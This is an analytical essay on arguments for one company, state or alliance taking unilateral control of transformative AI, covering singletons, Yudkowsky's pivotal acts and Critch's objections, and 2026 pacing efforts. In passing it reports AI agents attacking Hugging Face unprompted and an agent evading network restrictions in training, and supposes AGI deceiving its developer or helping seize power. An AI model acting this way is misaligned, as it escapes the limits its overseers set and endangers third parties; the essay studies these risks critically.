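# Taking control of transformative AI for the common good: the justifications and the plans for afterwards

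## The argument and its premises

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it. Some writers have argued that one company, one state or a small group should take control of the technology when it arrives, or keep the control it already has, without first getting everyone else's agreement. They usually argue either that such an actor could do enormous good, or that the alternatives are so bad that almost any careful steward would be an improvement. Many add that people can work out later how to govern the world.

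### From transformative AI to a singleton

People who make this argument take most of their vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A system far better than the best people at physics, persuasion, military planning and AI research would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not.

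Transformative AI need not be superintelligent, since cheap machines of roughly human ability could also remake an economy. But transformative AI and superintelligence may arrive close together. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) considers a scenario in which machines can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions build better ones, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. The paper assumes this scenario to study its politics and does not argue that it is likely.

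A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The size of the lead needed depends on the rivals. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than destroying them, because a nuclear power can destroy a rival's cities and still be unable to govern that rival or stop it from shooting back.

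The holder of such an advantage could form a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

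The holder of an advantage may decline to use it, so having one does not by itself create a singleton. The argument for taking control is about what the holder should do with the advantage.

### How near such power may be

A developer could gain a decisive lead by automating AI research, as Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the research group Forethought, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The first developer to do so gets a large boost in speed, so a small lead can become a big one within perhaps a year. Hundreds of researchers now work on a frontier model, and any of them might notice and report a leader who was making it serve private ends. Automation would replace them with obedient AI researchers, which might not report the leader.

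The share of this research that AI systems already do is therefore a rough gauge of how close such power is. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured. The figure is also less reliable than it looks, because Claude models both studied how staff carried out the tasks and assigned the level of automation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

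In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

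OpenAI reported a similar trend in *Research acceleration* (2026), where the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rises from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that part of that rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

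These numbers all measure speed, but a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead a company is. Two companies that both double their pace stay level. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. No company owned most of the hardware either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. So there is decent evidence that the mechanism Davidson describes has started, but little public evidence that it has yet put anyone far ahead. That seems enough to make the question practical.

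### Kinds of control

Arguments about "taking control" often run together cases that need different defences.

Seizure means taking power against the rules in force, while concentration means power gathering in few hands by any route, including lawful ones. Davidson lists three routes to one-party control of a country: a military coup, a group building its own armed force, and autocratisation, in which someone wins an election and then strips away the checks on the office. He gives Venezuela as an example of autocratisation, since it had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez won power. Autocratisation starts lawfully, as does the rise of a company that outcompetes all others until it is the only one left at the frontier. Unilateral control means that one actor holds decisive power over transformative AI without the agreement of the others affected, so a defence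 of it has to cover actors who keep such power as well as those who seize it.

Control can also be temporary or permanent. It is reliably temporary only if it ends even when its holder wants to keep it, so a stated end date is not enough. In today's world a badly run state loses people to emigration, falls behind its competitors, or faces intervention by its neighbours, and Bostrom observes that none of these would correct a bad singleton. He adds that good enough surveillance could make a singleton perpetually stable. That would be lock-in, a state of affairs that lasts indefinitely and that nobody can reverse.

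Authorisation also raises the question of who must give it. A national legislature can authorise a national AI project, but it cannot consent on behalf of people abroad. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence but still bears her share of the risk. Asking people for consent afterwards may not solve this problem. The same paper considers a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, and concludes that consent would no longer be good enough evidence that a deal was acceptable. If a population ratifies its new ruler after a year of conversation with the ruler's AI, it is therefore not clear that the population has authorised that ruler.

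These distinctions are independent of one another. An elected government might lawfully take emergency control of AI and never give it up, and a company that took control with no authority might still give it up within a month.

### A developer with a five-year promise

To test the argument, suppose a company, called here the five-year developer, has built an AI system that can halt every rival AI project in the world. The system does what the company's directors tell it to do, and using it hurts nobody. The directors believe that a competitor is months away from releasing something that could kill everyone. No law or treaty authorises them to intervene, but they intend to do so anyway. The literature calls such a step a pivotal act, meaning a single action, made possible by advanced AI, that ends the danger from all other AI projects. The directors publish a promise to hand over their power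 in five years, but they do not name a recipient because no suitable body exists yet.

This is an unauthorised seizure, and the only assurance that it is temporary is the directors' word. It is less clear whether it creates a singleton. Governments would still collect taxes and guard borders, but the developer could fend off any challenge to its position. If its system could also override governments on taxes and borders, they would govern only with the developer's permission, and the arrangement would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

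The case for letting the directors go ahead has six premises:

1. The benefit is very large.
2. No cooperative route would do as well.
3. The actor judges these two things reliably, and would use the power well.
4. The result entitles the actor to act without the consent of the people it affects.
5. The actor can settle the aftermath later, the aftermath being the political order that follows: who rules, by what right, and how others can replace them.
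6. The actor will then give the power up.

The five-year developer needs all of these premises. If the competitor's system is harmless, the directors have shut down the world's AI research for nothing. If the competitor would have agreed to stop when asked, or to stop under inspection, the directors should have tried that. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism through which developers in several countries could slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so. But a proposal is not yet a working mechanism, and the directors may say that they have only months.

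The argument relies on the premise about judgement in two ways. First, the directors' beliefs about the danger and the alternatives rest on their own assessment, which they make under competitive pressure and about a rival. If that assessment is unreliable, their confidence is no evidence that those beliefs are true. Second, if the directors would use the power badly, they will not produce the promised benefit, even if the original danger was real.

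Even if all of that is true, it shows at most that the outcome would be good, not that the directors may bring it about. A surgeon can correctly believe that an operation would save a patient who has refused it, and still have no right to operate. The premise about consent has to show that the directors may act. Evidence about AI cannot establish that premise, because it is a claim about who may do what to whom.

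The last two premises are that decisions about the aftermath can wait and that the directors will step down after five years. If the decisions cannot wait, perhaps because whoever holds power in the interval inevitably shapes what follows, then the directors are already choosing a constitution for the world while saying that they have left the choice open. If the directors will not step down, the argument has to justify indefinite rule by a company's board, and a case for five years of control does not justify that.

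The conclusion depends on all six premises, so doubts about them accumulate. As an illustration, someone who gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole set a chance of about 53% (0.9 to the sixth power). A defender may reply that slightly better than even odds are enough when the alternative is extinction. They would be assuming that a failed premise only wastes the effort, but some of the failures would leave the world with a permanent ruler whom nobody chose.

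Other versions of the argument need fewer or weaker premises. If an actor takes control temporarily and the old order then returns, the argument does not need the premise that the aftermath can wait, since there is no new order to design. The actor also needs to be fit only to carry out one task for a limited time, not to govern indefinitely. This is probably the most defensible form of the argument, but it applies only if the intervention is short and narrow enough that the old order still works at the end of it. Five years as the only developer of transformative AI may well be too long for that. An actor that openly means to rule permanently can drop the premise about giving up power, but it then faces a far heavier burden on judgement and consent. An actor with the real agreement of everyone affected could drop the premise about consent, but its control would then no longer be unilateral.

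### What the power would be for

"The benefit" in the first premise can mean preventing human extinction, stopping a worse ruler from taking power, or bringing abundance sooner. Each would justify a different amount of power for a different length of time.

Preventing extinction requires the power to stop dangerous projects everywhere but little else, so it does not justify taking over courts or budgets. Bostrom and colleagues come close to endorsing such a power, but only conditionally. They argue that if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, someone should have a feasible way to stabilise it in time, which might mean a singleton, intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of the dangerous technology. This justification lasts only as long as the danger does, and nobody can say in advance when the danger will end.

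Forestalling a worse ruler is a comparative aim, so it justifies enough power to keep the feared rival from gaining a decisive advantage, for as long as the rival might gain one. But two rivals who distrust each other can both sincerely invoke this aim, and each one's preparations then confirm the other's fears. In his note on singletons, Bostrom counts domination by one state, group or individual among the outcomes that a singleton might avert, but he has in mind a singleton formed before anyone gains the technological advantage, because it could share the benefits more fairly. His reasoning supports making a joint arrangement early rather than winning the race first and designing the arrangement afterwards.

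Abundance is the benefit that has been quantified. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give every person alive $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks that human-level machine intelligence could bring a doubling every year or even every month. But only the time saved over the cooperative route counts in favor of unilateral control. If cooperation would deliver the same wealth ten years later, the benefit is those ten years. They matter a great deal to people who would die in the meantime, but they hardly justify shutting down other developers, which might well delay abundance.

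Once the wealth exists, its holder would need only a little generosity to make everyone comfortable, which gives some support to defenders of unilateral control. Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to secure that generosity: spread influence among many actors with different values, or make sure that the one supremely powerful actor is generous. If a single developer is in control, the outcome depends entirely on the character of its directors.

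The five-year term fits none of these aims especially well. If the danger of extinction persists in the fifth year, the reasoning that justified the intervention also justifies staying on. If the feared rival collapses in the first year, the remaining four years are no longer justified. A director who cited a new benefit whenever the previous one no longer applied could defend a term of any length.

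## Proposals that a single developer should act

The five-year developer's plan resembles a real proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for two decades. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that the first project to control a sufficiently powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can do.

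### From a dangerous technology to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky expects that an AGI far more capable than people would kill everyone if its builders had failed to control its goals. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but no one would survive the first serious failure here to learn from it.

The ability to build such a system then spreads. Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are widely available, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful projects held back together, they would gain time, but weaker ones would eventually catch up unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

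Even if the first project's AI is safe, other projects remain a danger. The first project could restrict its system to harmless jobs, but Yudkowsky replies that such a system, like a sponge, would be harmless without preventing a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. So the first project has to carry out a pivotal act, which means stopping the others while it is still alone or nearly alone at the frontier.

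This reasoning shows at most that somebody, not necessarily a company, must stop the unsafe projects. An international moratorium would also count as a pivotal act if it held. The case for a single developer acting depends on the further claim that nobody else will act in time, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

Yudkowsky also argues that no weak act would be enough. If a weak and therefore harmless AI could do a task, people should already be able to do it. But people cannot stop the other developers, who do not want to stop and are about as capable as they are. If the task is beyond human ability, the AI has to find methods that its builders could not have found, and such a system is dangerous unless they have made it safe. He gives the example of an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on social media, which he thinks might improve public debate but would not stop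 any project.

The dilemma seems to me too quick in one place, or at least it takes the opponents' wishes as fixed.

An AI too weak to overpower anyone could change those wishes by demonstrating the danger, or could make an agreement easier to enforce by helping inspectors check who is training which models.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". He says he does not advocate it, because tiny machines that seek out chips in the open environment all over the world would be needlessly hard to make safe. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would need. It can also be used to test a safety proposal, by asking whether the proposed method could control a system strong enough to shut down every GPU in the world. He admits that the choice is also tactical, since every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will discuss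 politely and he wanted an example he could honestly disown.

That makes the argument hard to assess, since nobody can weigh the side effects of an act that its advocates will not name. Some defenders have proposed milder acts. Rob Bensinger, in a comment on a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, suggested using AGI to create fast-running emulations of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy less property, but it would give one organisation a permanent global intelligence service.

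Yudkowsky does not think that any developer is ready to act. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that current methods fall far short of even that. His argument therefore covers only what a company would have to do if it reached this standard, which he expects no company to meet.

### Critch's objections

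Critch answered the argument in two posts in 2022. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if a safe first project lets the others continue, one of them will probably cause it. However, he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows" in the second claim. A reader who accepts the original wording has already accepted that only the group could stop the other projects.

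His main objection is that the inference leaves out an option. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to wait until the last minute and do everything by force, or make every judgement itself.

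Critch also thinks the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. A company that plans to shut down its rivals has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with it. A feeling of "us against them" may hold a small team together, but it fades as the team grows and people move between companies. Staff start to distrust colleagues who sound like outsiders. The chief executive also has reason to worry, because employees who would violate a rival's property for the greater good might do the same to their employer. If the team does get its powerful system, it will feel pressure to use the system before competitors can interfere, which makes a rash decision hard to stop.

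Departing staff would spread word of the plan, so rival developers would learn that this company was willing to attack their hardware. They might fear for their physical safety as well as their business. Each would then have a stronger reason to build transformative AI first, and to take more risks to do so, both to protect itself and to make sure its own theory of safety prevailed.

One commenter replied that developers already have more than enough incentive to race, so intending a pivotal act adds little. The events of 2026 give this some support, since the leading companies have raced hard without announcing any such plan. But fear of losing customers is different from fear of sabotage, and a company can respond to the first without preparing for a fight. Critch's predictions are plausible but untested, because no leading developer has openly adopted a pivotal act as its goal.

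William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, recalls a discussion of whether the company should promise not to release systems it had rated a critical risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one. OpenAI made the promise after Saunders and several others argued for it. This is one person's recollection, and releasing a product is not the same as attacking a rival, but the executive was asking for the same freedom to impose a risk on the world if the company thought it was right.

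Critch supports humanity having an emergency capacity to shut down AI hardware, for use against a system that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is developing AGI recklessly, but he opposes AGI developers planning to build that capacity themselves. A developer would probably rely on its own AGI to design or carry out the intervention, and that AGI might be deceiving it. The developer would also have a commercial stake in the emergency it was judging.

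In his second post, Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome from a pivotal act. Several states and companies could each set up part of an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a distributed network of devices able to disable infrastructure that appears to be running rogue AI. No single institution would have changed the world on its own. Critch says this is harder to coordinate and does not predict that it will succeed, but he claims it is safer and more practical than a plan for one institution to do everything.

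Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounds gentle because it is vague about who runs the devices, who monitors every computer, and what happens to a country that refuses. The objection is fair, since a shared system that disables hardware is still coercive and Critch had not designed one. But the same questions apply equally to a lone developer, and a body of several states has at least some members who can object when the others misuse it.

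The term "pivotal act" is itself disputed. In a LessWrong discussion titled *pivotal acts means something specific*, one contributor objects that it draws an artificial line between acts that save the world and everything else, and so encourages heroic plans, which rarely make complex systems safer. Bensinger wants to keep the term and discuss it openly, in case such an act proves necessary. He estimated that if humanity is saved, there is about a 2 to 5% chance that a distributed process will have saved it. The commenter arguing with him gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds. They differ because Bensinger expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly, leaving no time for gradual measures, while his opponent expects many small changes to add up.

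### Gain-of-function research and the odds of cooperation

The best-known reply to Critch concerns gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly in order to study it. One commenter pointed out that by 2022 the world had seen many alarming demonstrations and had many regulatory ideas, but still had not banned the work. This should have been an easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry depends on creating one. Yudkowsky challenged people to get gain-of-function research banned before talking about the much harder task of dealing with AI.

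The comparison weakens the idea that evidence leads smoothly to regulation, but it is less reliable as a forecast about AI. As another commenter argued, dangerous pathogens mostly threaten individuals, whereas an AI able to overthrow a government threatens the people who make the laws. Officials who neglect the first danger may react quickly to the second. About a year later, the commenter who had made the comparison wrote that he should probably lose some credit as a forecaster because the world had moved marginally closer to stopping AI capabilities work, though he still expected no ban.

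The same commenter made a second criticism, which I would rank above the first.

 

Critch lists the drawbacks of aiming to act alone but never compares its chance of success with that of acting together. Critch objected that a commenter was ignoring how the intention to act alone affects the world before the act. The commenter answered that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of achieving a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after rivals have reacted to the plan.

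The comparison is the right one to ask for, but the commenter does not mention that his figure implies acting together has at most a 1% chance of success. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, and the probability that acting alone succeeds cannot exceed 1. For someone who gives cooperation a 10% chance, acting alone can be at most ten times as likely to work, and that would require it to be certain to work. Nobody in the exchange derived either number.

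Success also has to mean more than stopping the other projects. In the commenter's comparison, a unilateral act that stopped them would count as a success even if it started a war or left a permanent tyrant in power.

Other commenters sought a middle position. One suggested a norm that good people who find themselves with the first AI capable of a pivotal act should use it to carry one out. He reasoned that bad actors would ignore any norm against doing so, so it would restrain only the well-meaning. But nearly every team thinks of itself as well-meaning, and the unilateralist's curse, by which the most optimistic member of a group tends to act for all of them, gives a reason to distrust whichever team moves first. Another commenter proposed that a developer should try to persuade governments and keep the unilateral act as a backup. Someone replied that the plan was reasonable but that everything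 would depend on when the developer gave up on persuasion, and an impatient developer might give up almost at once. Governments that knew about the backup would also be negotiating under a threat.

Another argument was that the developer's intentions hardly matter, because an aligned AGI (one that reliably does what its makers would want) would talk its owners out of a pivotal act if the act were a mistake. This assumes that the owners have already solved alignment and will listen to the AGI. It also doesn't address the years before the AGI exists, when rivals are judging how much to fear the developer.

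### Governing the rivals afterwards

One commenter on Critch's first post asked what the successful team should do the next day, when every government would regard it as an enemy. If the team had destroyed the world's AI chips, countries would rebuild the factories and carry on, more hostile than before. So the team would need to be able to resist every army on Earth, and then either become the government or control the existing ones.

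Yudkowsky accepts that destroying chips once would only cause a costly delay, and says that an act counts as pivotal if it suspends AGI development indefinitely "pending an unlock". Someone would have to control that unlock and decide which computers are too powerful, whether a hospital or a weather service may have an exemption, what happens to engineers who design chips to evade the rule, and when the suspension ends. These are the powers of a legislature, a court and a police force, even if whoever holds them governs nothing else.

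Defenders can reply that the holder need not use those powers for anything else. Nate Soares wants whoever ends the danger to leave the long-run future open for others to decide. A developer that held the powers for five years could promise the same, but it would still have to rule on disputed cases every week, with no appeal beyond its own board, and each ruling would make some companies and countries stronger than others. An indefinite suspension of AGI development also doesn't fit the most defensible form of the argument, which was a short, narrow intervention followed by a return to the old order.

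Yudkowsky concedes much of the political difficulty. Asked whether the nearest authority would arrest the team and confiscate its AI, he said he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to act, since neither the owners of the big laboratories nor their governments would knowingly go along. He found it easier to picture an emergency pact between a developer and a small state such as Singapore than to picture anyone solving alignment. His questioner doubted that a small state could keep the system once larger states wanted it. By 2023 Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a pivotal act, was publicly calling for collective action in which governments would track GPUs and stop large training runs.

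### Cooperation in 2026

Critch's proposal depended on outsiders responding to evidence. That evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research could speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Zvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this research, which they said the world currently lacks (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier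 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down together, but it doesn't show that anyone can do so yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all would prefer a general slowdown to a general race. But several leaders now say they would slow down if the others did. If they mean it, their problem is one of assurance, which reliable inspection could solve. We cannot tell from these statements alone which problem they face, because a company that intended to carry on regardless would have every reason to say the same thing.

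In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had changed his mind, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support.

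Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would help against misuse but would do little about the danger in Yudkowsky's argument, which comes from building the system, even if the company never releases it.

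Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given Beijing some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he also wants restrictions on advanced chips going to China, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from an agreed limit.

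However, governments have shown that they can stop a developer. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. This weakens the analogy with gain-of-function research, because officials acted within months on evidence about what a model could do. But they were restricting access to finished models from domestic companies, and a state that can do that may still be unable to stop training abroad.

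A call published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the frontier laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. It predicted that AI would advance faster than governments could legislate. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already proposed that developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause if they detected such capabilities. There is still no signed agreement with a body responsible for enforcing it.

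Developers have also stopped work on their own. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. These pauses show that a developer can sometimes stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that developers would cooperate, since a company whose agents are breaking out of their test environments has its own reasons to stop.

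Anthropic's decision in November is a better test, because no single breakdown forced it. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will also try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to research more capable successors. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

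Sceptics doubt that even this delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic kept releasing new products, and it had already told investors in October, before its shares began trading, about a delay of more than a month. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some, but they have no power to extend the delay. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that by staying at the front to set an example on safety, Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race.

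The delays are short. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and it slows frontier development overall only if the other leading developers also wait. Yudkowsky would say that even two years only postpones the problem. He thinks a worldwide halt in hardware and software is necessary, and nothing that happened in 2026 came close to that.

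It is nevertheless hard to maintain that cooperation has less than a 1% chance, as the claim about orders of magnitude requires. Within five months of one alarming incident, rival executives had endorsed common limits, a government had restricted frontier models, and a leading company had delayed its next model. Saunders argues that anyone who thinks a race unavoidable should at least attempt negotiation, because trying sacrifices little compared with racing, and those who never try will help bring about the race they expect. A developer that turned to force now could not claim to have exhausted the options for cooperation.

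A single developer would also lack the means to carry out a pivotal act. The act requires an AI that can complete an enormous task in the open world without exceeding its instructions, and the summer's incidents happened because developers could not keep much weaker agents inside a test.

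## Proposals that one state or alliance should keep the lead

A government has an army, a legal system, and voters who can remove it, all of which the five-year developer lacks. Several writers therefore want a state or a group of states to hold the lead in transformative AI. Most of them fear that an authoritarian rival will develop it first. They disagree mainly about how many countries to include in the project and what to offer the rest.

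### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China is still in the race to build it. According to the EA Forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he worries that a Chinese victory could produce a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. The main benefit he promises from keeping the lead is avoiding that regime, and a comfortable lead would also leave time for safety work at the critical moment.

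In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to seem inattentive at first and then suddenly take charge, as it did in the Second World War, while the leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He presents this largely as a forecast, but he clearly also wants it, because he thinks no start-up is fit to command such a weapon.

He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on who may build it. He says much less about the aftermath. He trusts the American constitution and the military chain of command to restrain whoever runs the project.

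The offer would give China nothing until it had lost the race, and by then the United States would gain little by honoring it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because nobody believes a promise if its maker will profit from breaking it when the time comes. China's leaders could foresee this, so they would have the strongest reason to disrupt the project shortly before the offer arrived.

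The idea has had some official support. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The same report claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. If that is true, a national project would start with a smaller lead than its sponsors think.

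*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether governments need to own the technology. Every tank depends on electricity, but private companies developed electric power and the state remained a customer. This example is a good reply to the claim that governments always nationalise militarily useful inventions, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to give its first owner an advantage that electricity never gave anyone.

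*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his forecast helps cause the race it describes, because officials who come to see AI as a matter of national survival will turn to military measures. Critch similarly argued that developers' intention to act alone could do harm before they acted.

### Amodei's alliance of democracies

Dario Amodei proposed a broader arrangement in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even the worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

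Amodei thought that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and that the democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He called the hopeful version of this an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He said little else about the aftermath, and the comparison is not encouraging for people in countries that lost in 1991. He also left open who would decide whether a country counts as a democracy, and what would happen if a coalition member stopped being one.

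*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) deals with part of this gap. Amodei still wants democracies to have the strongest AI and to deny chips to China, but he now treats democracies as a source of danger too. Their armies and intelligence services have so far needed many people to cooperate, some of whom would refuse to turn on their own population. AI tools need far fewer people. He would therefore let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He also says that others need to watch AI companies, including his own.

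This is a real change, because the earlier essay more or less assumed the coalition's good character, but the new limits mostly protect the coalition's own citizens. Amodei also worries that powerful AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and Beijing would presumably have the same worry if the coalition's plan succeeded. His September proposal to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments does more to address that concern, but he combined it with tighter restrictions on chips.

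### Sharing the lead with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for an allied project. Belfield imagines a partnership between the US government, leading Western companies, and allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth. The partners would begin with a pilot, build a larger computing cluster every year or two, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Companies would not be banned from training their own frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively.

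Belfield compares an allied project with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He ranks the national project below the private one on peacefulness, racing and misuse. A government can use advanced AI against its own democracy, and other states have more to fear from a government than from a company.

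The allied project's high ratings depend on the allies having some power over it, and the plan is weak on this point. Belfield thinks consensus or majority voting would risk gridlock or leave Washington outvoted, so the US government would probably make the decisions and notify or consult its allies. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Allies could still threaten to leave, which would give them some leverage at first, because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the chips. They would have much less leverage once the partnership had trained a system that could design replacements for both.

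The Manhattan Project is a precedent for an ally losing its say over a weapon its scientists had helped to build. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without each other's consent. Britain gave up this veto in January 1948, two years after the war. By then, Belfield notes, the Americans had shut Britain and Canada out of decisions and denied them access to the weapon.

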